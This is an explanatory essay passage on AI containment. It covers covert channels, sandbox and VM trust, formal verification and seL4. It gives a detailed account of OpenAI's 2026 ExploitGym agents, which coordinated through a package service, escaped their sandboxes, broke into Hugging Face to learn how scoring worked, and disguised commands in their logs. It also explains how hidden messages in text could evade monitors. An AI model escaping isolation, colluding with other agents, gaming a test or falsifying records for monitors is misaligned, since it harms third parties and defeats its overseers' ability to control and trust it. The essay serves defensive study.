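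Engineers can seldom find every hidden channel, so they also try to slow the ones that remain. The US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria accepted channels slower than one bit per second for most purposes and classed anything above 100 bits per second as high. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes just over four minutes to leak, while a terabyte of model weights takes about 250,000 years. A speed limit therefore protects weights very well but does almost nothing to protect passwords. It also does little to stop two agents from cooperating, since a 100-character note takes less than 15 minutes to send.

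### What each barrier has to trust

The trusted computing base of a sandbox is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the sandbox to contain an AI system. A bug anywhere in this base may let the system escape, so engineers try to keep it small. If each thousand lines of code has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent could use to escape, a trusted computing base of 10,000 lines has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For a million lines, the chance is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can search thousands of times for a flaw that a human attacker might never find.

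The usual ways to isolate a system differ mainly in what they have to trust.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A restricted view of a computer, whose kernel (the core of the operating system) it shares with other programs | The whole shared kernel, the container's settings and the hardware |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own operating system | The software that runs the simulation, including its imitation disks and screens, and the hardware |
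| Separate hardware | A real computer that does nothing else | The network equipment and the software built into the chips |
| Physical disconnection | A computer with no network link | The people and storage devices that go in and out |

A container uses few resources and starts quickly, but it exposes a kernel with millions of lines of code to the agent inside. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a container specialist, concludes that "containers don't contain" because kernels have vulnerabilities. It also warns that one common remedy may make things worse.

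A virtual machine usually has a smaller trusted computing base, though not always small enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits tested whether an OpenAI cybersecurity model could break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough to convince the researcher that it could. Even a display gave it more to attack. The finding concerns off-the-shelf virtual machines. Engineers can reduce the risk by removing displays and other parts that an agent doesn't need, but every virtual machine still needs some software to run it.

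An AI system on separate hardware doesn't share a kernel, processor or memory with other software, which also removes many hidden channels. Physically disconnecting that hardware from networks isolates it further, but people still have to bring in data and take out results. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably travelled on removable drives to reach control systems that had no internet connection. Disconnection is also expensive for AI companies, because a leading model trains on thousands of chips and they would have to disconnect a whole data centre.

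Every row of the table needs one more entry for any outside service the isolated system can use, because that service becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to attack a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no permission to contact the other agents.

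The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal package service that could download from the internet. By Lampson's rule, Artifactory had to be either trustworthy or confined, and it was neither. It had vulnerabilities that nobody knew about, and its makers had not designed it to hide users' activity from one another. Many sandboxes also used the same login. The agents could therefore leave each other messages in Artifactory without exploiting any vulnerability. They later exploited several, which gave them access to the internet.

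The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined what happened between 8 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

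According to OpenAI, from 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

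The agents were trying to cheat on a test that many of them could not pass, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. METR concluded they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

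Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while some objected or withdrew. The few refusals made little difference, because a barrier that would stop almost any single agent may not stop a large group. Once the agents had a message board, all of them could benefit from one agent's success. OpenAI had designed its sandboxes for agents that worked separately, so its threat model left out the coordination that made these agents most dangerous.

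### Seven weeks of warnings

The agents had been communicating since 12 May, when one left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. By 26 May they had reached the internet. OpenAI had several chances to stop them before July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
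|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Engineers rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
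| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. The rebuild in early July closed the routes that the responders knew about and happened to erase the message board, but the agents were back on the internet by a different route within about a day of the tests resuming. They then built a new message board out of a part of Artifactory meant for organising files.

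OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the work of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The delay matters because an engineer who thinks the problem is a crashed server will repair the server and restart the job, which in this case was the cause.

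Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI has programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they should do better on it than on an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the run in response. On 27 June the responders had a broadly correct description of what was happening, and they let the run continue.

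The agents also tried to falsify the records that a monitor would read. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that an agent had disguised which command it was running. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale, but the software that records an agent's actions is part of the trusted computing base for detecting an escape, so it needs the same protection as the sandbox.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the record of missed warnings comes from OpenAI. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so OpenAI's admissions are easier to believe than its estimate of what the new monitors would have caught.

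### The September pause

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Then isolation failed again. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI caught an agent contacting a chatbot on the internet through a basic network service. That service isn't meant to carry conversations, so the agent had found a hidden channel in Lampson's sense.

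OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because of an unexplained connection, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It had not treated such a connection as a reason to stop in May or June. The consequences were much smaller than in July, but a research model still found a way out after OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its network controls.

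Green writes that Anthropic has discovered incidents similar to OpenAI's in its own cybersecurity tests, and that Google coaxed its Gemini model into mild attacks on some websites. Public cases are a poor guide to which company isolates its models best, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

### OpenAI's offline world

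In its redesign, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single sandbox, service or computer. The plan it published in August puts two separate sets of network controls around risky work, one at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. Neither agents nor the services they use should be able to change those controls. Code that a model writes has to run in a virtual machine. Engineers also have to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that could provide a way around the barriers, as Artifactory did.

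Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models now use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live internet. A model can still learn to search for a page and read it. But when it follows a link, the request goes to OpenAI's copy, so a stolen password is useless and an attack on a website reaches only a stored page.

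A stored copy goes out of date and can't do everything a live service does, such as confirm a booking. If it keeps any trace of agents' requests that other agents can see, it may also become another message board. The agents in July first discovered each other because Artifactory showed them which packages others had downloaded. An offline library is therefore safest if it never changes in response to the agents using it. This is difficult to achieve, because agents can learn something about a shared computer's other users even from the way it slows down when busy.

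OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. Testers who always start inside the innermost sandbox learn little about the outer barriers if the first one holds, so to test an outer barrier they have to start as if the inner ones had already failed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be separate.

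The first kind of weakness suggests that Trail of Bits' warning applies beyond off-the-shelf products. The third is probably the hardest to eliminate, since any resource that two tasks share might carry a signal between them. It is far better for OpenAI's own testers to find these flaws than for a model in training to find them. Engineers can fix the flaws they know about, but the testers may have missed others, particularly any that only a more capable model could find.

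The final part of the redesign is a faster way to stop. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is impressive for a large computing cluster, but it covers only the last stage of a response. If n agents each take r actions a minute, the number of actions before they stop is

n × r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt).

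Suppose 700 agents each take one action a minute, or about 400 actions in 35 seconds. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the work. In that hour the agents would take 42,000 actions. If nobody detected them for 11 days, the time between their return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July, they would take about 11 million.

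OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, which would shorten the time taken to decide whether to stop. But stopping a test cannot retrieve data that has already got out or remove what the agents left behind. In July, responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents created.

### How engineers reacted

Much of the criticism was about ordinary precautions. Green complains that OpenAI's security team saw the message board in May and did nothing, then rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing a Linux vulnerability that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's account confirms that agents used a publicly known Linux flaw on 19 July to take control of the underlying machine. The company has emphasised the previously unknown vulnerabilities, which no patch could have fixed in advance, but installing patches promptly and giving each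 job its own login would still have made the agents' work harder.

These precautions would probably have limited the damage, but Schneier's post is a reason to doubt they would have been enough. An agent that can find new flaws in a virtual machine could escape even if every patch were installed. Engineers who take both criticisms seriously have to take the routine precautions and also assume that some barriers will still fail.

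Advisers who commented for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left open which standards, controls and governance the rest of the industry should adopt. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, written two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026) granted that AI was making real advances in attacking computers but urged colleagues to keep the event in perspective. He was writing a month before METR and OpenAI published the number of agents and the list of missed warnings.

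In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning and suggests that it might be the last one. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) reports that another investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, thinks nobody has a good method for understanding or overseeing what a swarm of agents is doing.

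The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published a similar argument in December. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control, which both containment and control require, has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

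OpenAI's timeline supports Verma up to a point. The agents' return to the internet on 8 July went undetected for 11 days, and the company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement before it knew that its own agents were responsible. But people saw the earlier activity twice, so more sensors would not have helped in late June unless the staff on call also had instructions to stop a test whenever agents communicated without permission. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

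### When the answer has to leave the sandbox

Isolating the agents from each other and the internet would probably have prevented the July attack, even if the agents had been no more honest. This is a strong argument for isolating tests and training runs, where a stored copy of the web is usually a good enough substitute for the live internet.

The argument for isolation is weaker for AI systems that do useful work, because their results have to reach somebody. Suppose a sealed data centre runs a model that writes software for hospitals, and a technician carries each finished program out on a disk. The model can do harm without a hidden channel by putting a flaw in a program, which the technician will then deliver. Slowing these deliveries won't help much, because one flawed program may be enough to cause the harm.

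An isolated AI system could hide messages in the ordinary text it writes. If a report contains 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, the system can choose among 2^20 versions, or about a million, that all mean the same to a human reader. Another copy of the model could decode the choice. The operators could have a separate program reword every report, which would destroy most of these signals. Rewording would leave the report's argument intact, though, and that argument may persuade somebody to do something dangerous.

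In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that a person guarding an isolated AI might agree to release it. He played the AI in two typed conversations, and both guards let him out, although they had expected to refuse. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody can judge what persuaded the guards or whether trained guards would have done better. The July incident offers more recent evidence, although it involves AI agents persuading other agents. One agent hesitated because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. In June, human staff had let the test continue without being persuaded to.

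Operators can reduce this risk by restricting the model's output, which also helps against prompt injection. If a model may answer only yes or no, operators can decide beforehand what they would do in either case and make sure that both actions are acceptable. But most people want much more than yes-or-no answers from a capable model.

Most commercial uses give up isolation. Customers want agents that can send email, change files and use live websites, so a model trained in a sealed environment may be running on the open internet soon afterwards. Isolation limits the harm a model can do during training and gives researchers time to study it, but it doesn't limit what the model can do after release. OpenAI has therefore begun to ask for safeguards beyond isolation, including structured safety documentation before any major training run continues (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

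Isolation works best when the people outside can check a result without trusting the system that produced it. A mathematical proof is the clearest case, because a small program can verify every step, whoever wrote it. Its users have to trust only the checker and their own statement of what they wanted proved. A new drug is harder to check, because trials take years and may still miss a rare side effect. Strategic advice is harder still, because a government may learn whether it was sound only after acting on it. Some computer scientists argue from the theory of computation that no general method can guarantee containment for every possible program, but an engineer has to contain only a particular system, and can choose one whose results are easy to verify.

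## Mathematical proofs of safety

Safety testing shows only how a program behaved on the inputs tried. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Formal verification covers every input at once by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour.

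### A tank that never overflows

Suppose a controller runs the pump that fills a hospital's water tank. At the start of each minute it reads the water level. If the level is 90 cm or lower, it may run the pump for that minute, and otherwise it keeps the pump off. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 cm. The engineers assume that the pump raises the level by at most 8 cm a minute, and that the level can't rise while the pump is off. The proof has three steps:

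1. The tank starts with a level of 100 cm or lower.
2. If the level is at most 100 cm at the start of a minute, it stays within the limit during that minute. From 90 cm or lower, the pump can bring it to 98 cm at most. From anywhere between 90 and 100 cm, the pump is off and the level can't rise.
3. The limit therefore holds in the first minute, so it holds in the second, and in every minute after that.

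Mathematicians call "the level is at most 100 cm" an invariant, because it is true at the start and every step keeps it true. Finding a suitable invariant for a large program is often hard, but a computer can check the finished proof.

The engineers didn't have to know how much water the hospital uses, exactly how fast the pump is, or how the controller decides whether to run the pump at low levels. An AI system with billions of weights could make that decision, and the proof would still hold as long as a few lines of ordinary code kept the pump off above 90 cm.

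But the assumptions might be false. If the sensor reads 5 cm too low, the controller could start the pump at a true level of 95 cm and fill the tank to 103 cm. The engineers could repair the proof by adding this error to their assumptions and lowering the cut-off to 85 cm. If rain came in through a broken lid, the level would rise with the pump off, and the proof would no longer apply. The specification might also be wrong. A controller that never runs the pump would satisfy it, but the hospital would run out of water.

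### What the seL4 proofs cover

Engineers have proved much larger programs correct. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. In 2009, its developers finished the first major proof, which shows that the C code they wrote does exactly what the specification requires. For some processors, another proof shows that the machine code does the same, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

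Further proofs show that seL4 isolates the programs running on it. Without permission, no program can change another's data, interfere with its use of the computer or obtain its confidential information. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

All of this depends on conditions that seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel have to be correct. The hardware has to work as the engineers' model predicts. Devices that can write directly to memory mustn't overwrite the kernel. The proof about secrets also leaves out timing, so it doesn't cover the hidden channel in Lampson's tax-program example.

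In more than 15 years of seL4's use, its developers have found no case of the verified code departing from its specification. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code that the kernel relies on, including the start-up code. This is strong evidence that the proofs work and that the remaining problems should be expected in the unverified code. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood authorised attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a US military research programme.

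seL4 enforces the permissions it is given, whether or not they are wise. Even a perfect kernel would have let OpenAI's agents exchange messages through Artifactory, because they had permission to use that package service. Such a kernel might have helped in July 2026, when agents used a known Linux flaw to take over a machine.

### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, set out the argument against containment from the theory of computation. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Their argument goes like this:

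1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

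They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain it. They accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be restricted in that way.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion, because engineers need proofs about particular programs rather than a checker that works for all of them. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to verify. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

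The reply could go further, because seL4 does run arbitrary programs. Its proofs show that no program can exceed its permissions, and they don't require predicting what the program will do. Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, as stopping every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. An engineer can drop the second requirement and block any program that arrives without a proof of safety. This is consistent with the theorem, though it blocks some harmless programs.

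Proving that an AI system is safe remains difficult in practice. CSER acknowledges that the consequences of running a complex program may be very hard to predict, and an AI system can cause harm through outputs that its owner permits.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof from what a program does to what happens in the world as a result. They note that OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe AI system would have three components besides the AI itself:

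- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the tank, it is the 100 cm limit.
- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, such as how fast the pump can raise the water.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

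Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so level 4 on one isn't equivalent to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No measurable guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A panel of people judges safety | Improvised tests |
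| 2 | A learned model that people can compare with scientific theories | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully checked | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it fits the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking its terms to real things | Automated search for failures |
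| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have checked | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for broad safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
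| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A valid upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. One system could model its own sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

A doubtful world model weakens even a perfect proof, and they give a formula for how much. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

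(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the tank's world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a year is only about 59%. For one day it is 99.86%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless engineers verify it again. The time limit helps only if someone checks the model during each interval, because multiplying 365 daily guarantees together still gives about 59%.

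They would also have software check for observations that contradict the world model. If the tank's level rose while the pump was off, for example, the software could hand control to a simpler backup system.

### The claim that only proof will do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task. Such a system would probably find any vulnerability that a proof hadn't ruled out, but it can't prove something false or do something impossible, no matter how intelligent it is.

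The program that checks a proof needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could let an AI system they don't trust write both a program and a proof that it is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro want software to carry such proofs and chips to run only software that does. They give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety. They expect most of the software in use to be ordinary code, because neural networks such as language models seem too messy to verify.

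Omohundro has since said that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that any safety property a system really has must have a proof. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem for the second point. He complains that critics reversed his claim, taking it to mean that formal methods can guarantee any property somebody might want.

That theorem is weaker than he suggests, because it guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from a given set of axioms. A system might be safe because of a fact missing from the axioms, just as the tank was safe only while its lid kept the rain out. And even if proof is the only way to get a guarantee, a guarantee may be impossible for the harms that matter most.

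### Moving the difficulty

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a language model with a few billion weights is far too large to verify. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with him on this point. They would leave the model unverified and have a gatekeeper check each output before it could affect the world. The code that keeps the hospital's pump off above 90 cm is a very simple gatekeeper.

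Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how much is left to check after the problem is moved. seL4's users have to trust a short list of conditions instead of thousands of lines of code, so moving the problem left them much less to check. For a chatbot, the world model would have to include everyone who might read its answers, and would be far more complicated than the chatbot's own code.

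### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, another critic, doubts that anyone can build good enough models for the most serious AI threats. As an example of what verification does today, he cites the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the lander's software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but nobody proved that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

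A virus is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell with two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. The human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole body for years. The simulation would also need measurements to start from, and researchers at Google had recorded only about a millionth of one human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes.

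Ammann, who helped write the 2024 proposal, replied that a model can be true without being exact. The tank's engineers assumed that the pump adds "at most 8 cm", which covers every speed up to that limit. Similarly, she would reject any virus with a protein that could get it into a human cell. This rule would block some useful gene therapies, but it requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body.

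Such a model is safe only if it includes every route to harm, because cautious estimates for the routes it includes do not protect against one it omits. Ammann's check leaves out a route that Dickson had already mentioned, which is inserting DNA into human cells with gene-editing tools.

Omohundro's simpler answer is to have a board of biologists approve a list of safe sequences and have engineers prove that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. He says he never proposed that software should decide which sequences are safe. The 2023 paper does read that way, since it says that AI would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and Hatfield-Dodds took the proposal to require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The approved list is a much better idea because biologists' judgement replaces the hardest part of the world model, so the proof only has to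 cover the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing than it sounds, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The attacker's model may also exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can check it.

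### Specifying harm

Many kinds of harm have no clear limit like the water tank's. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about whether some of the results are harmful. A designer could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but that makes specification gaming more likely.

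Even when everything involved is software, proving that a program resists attacks is different from proving that it won't attack other systems. One reader of Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Every request the program sends might look ordinary, so the proof would have to cover the code of all the systems it might contact, including flaws their owners haven't found.

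Ammann responds that engineers can list the states a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in general. She thinks this approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots.

She also proposes a way to limit hidden messages. An AI system could be allowed to answer only questions that have exactly one correct answer, and be required to prove that no other answer is correct. It could then only choose whether to give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, its choice could carry about 10 bits. Another reader asked how much valuable work would fit this rule. The share is probably small, because most useful requests, such as a plan for a new hospital, have an enormous number of acceptable answers.

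Hatfield-Dodds still objected that advocates describe narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the method is feasible, and the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. He dismissed the research as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. His complaint about shifting scope is strong, and Ammann largely concedes it by listing the uses that are suitable. Hatfield-Dodds is less persuasive when he says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The guarantee depends on the world model, and operators use monitoring to find out when that model is wrong.

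### Connecting the proof to the machine

Mathematicians can check each other's proofs without trusting each other, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope that companies and governments could check proofs about AI in the same way. Dickson objects that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesis machine without knowing whether it describes the machine in the room, which might have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet knows even less about the system they are using. Dickson expects that any such guarantee would require continual physical inspections, which would create security risks of their own.

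Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. These would make substitution harder, but she agrees that somebody still has to trust the hardware.

People also have to be willing to follow the plan. Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also doesn't think it would be enough to build AI tools that only answer questions, because a user could ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat, and a few lines of code would turn the tool into an agent.

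Omohundro thinks this is why the hardware has to enforce the rules. But he also expects that models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of harm, and says his long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single verified infrastructure. That would take far more than good engineering, because one country or company could undo it by selling unrestricted chips.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

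When these arguments began, experts had to do most of the proving by hand, which made verification too expensive for almost all software. AI has since made it much cheaper. In October 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that computers run.

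In November, Google DeepMind released proofs about Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how a team of AI agents wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step:

1. An agent drafts a specification under human guidance, and people approve it.
2. A mathematical description of the processor defines what each machine instruction does.
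3. Other agents search for proofs without human help.
4. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), says only that there are more than three million lines of proof. Among other things, the proofs show that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. They are the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used program of this kind.

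The checker checks the millions of lines, so nobody has to read them. People do have to trust the 26,000 lines, which are more than twice the length of seL4's verified code, and an error in them could make a valid proof misleading.

The British government's main investment in this field has changed direction too. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Funded projects* puts its backing at £59 million. The programme originally planned to train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, but dropped that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain the skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the training went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

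The programme, which Ammann now directs, has its first applications in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. For systems with neural networks, ARIA's researchers are also looking for certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The invariant for the water tank is a simple example.

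The programme also changed its focus, and this change matters more to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on this had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

### What cheaper proofs change

A safety proof for an AI system needs an accurate world model, a specification that includes the harms people care about, a demonstration that the system's actions meet the specification, and a machine that behaves as the proof assumes. AI has made the demonstration much easier. Dickson predicted this, and expected modelling and specification to remain hard. The impressive proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries concern software, so they don't refute that expectation.

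The earlier inequality for doubtful assumptions shows that a proof does not reduce the chance that its assumptions are false. When proofs take less work, people can prove some of these assumptions as theorems. seL4's developers believe they could in theory do this for all their current assumptions about assembly code and start-up code. But nobody can prove as a theorem that the lid on the tank is intact or that a biologist is right about a virus.

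AI can also help write specifications and look for cases that their writers forgot. But as Ammann notes, people then have to trust the specification as they once trusted the program. An AI system that writes both can't get a false proof past the checker, but it could propose a specification with a convenient gap and then give a valid proof that its program satisfies it. Somebody has to read the specification closely enough to notice the gap, and there will be many more specifications to read when proofs are easy to produce.

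For now, formal verification is probably most promising for the software around an AI system. Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it, welcomes AI-written verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Others in the same discussion replied that computer security is part of AI safety, since a developer that can't protect its models' weights can't control who uses them. Their argument is stronger where the aim is to bound harm, because a flaw in a kernel, virtual machine or permission check can defeat the isolation that the rest of the design relies on. These components also have exact specifications to verify them against.

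Engineers would still have to think of the right property to prove. A proof could have ruled out the way OpenAI's agents discovered each other through Artifactory, but only if somebody had specified that one agent must never see any trace of another.

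## Independent layers of protection

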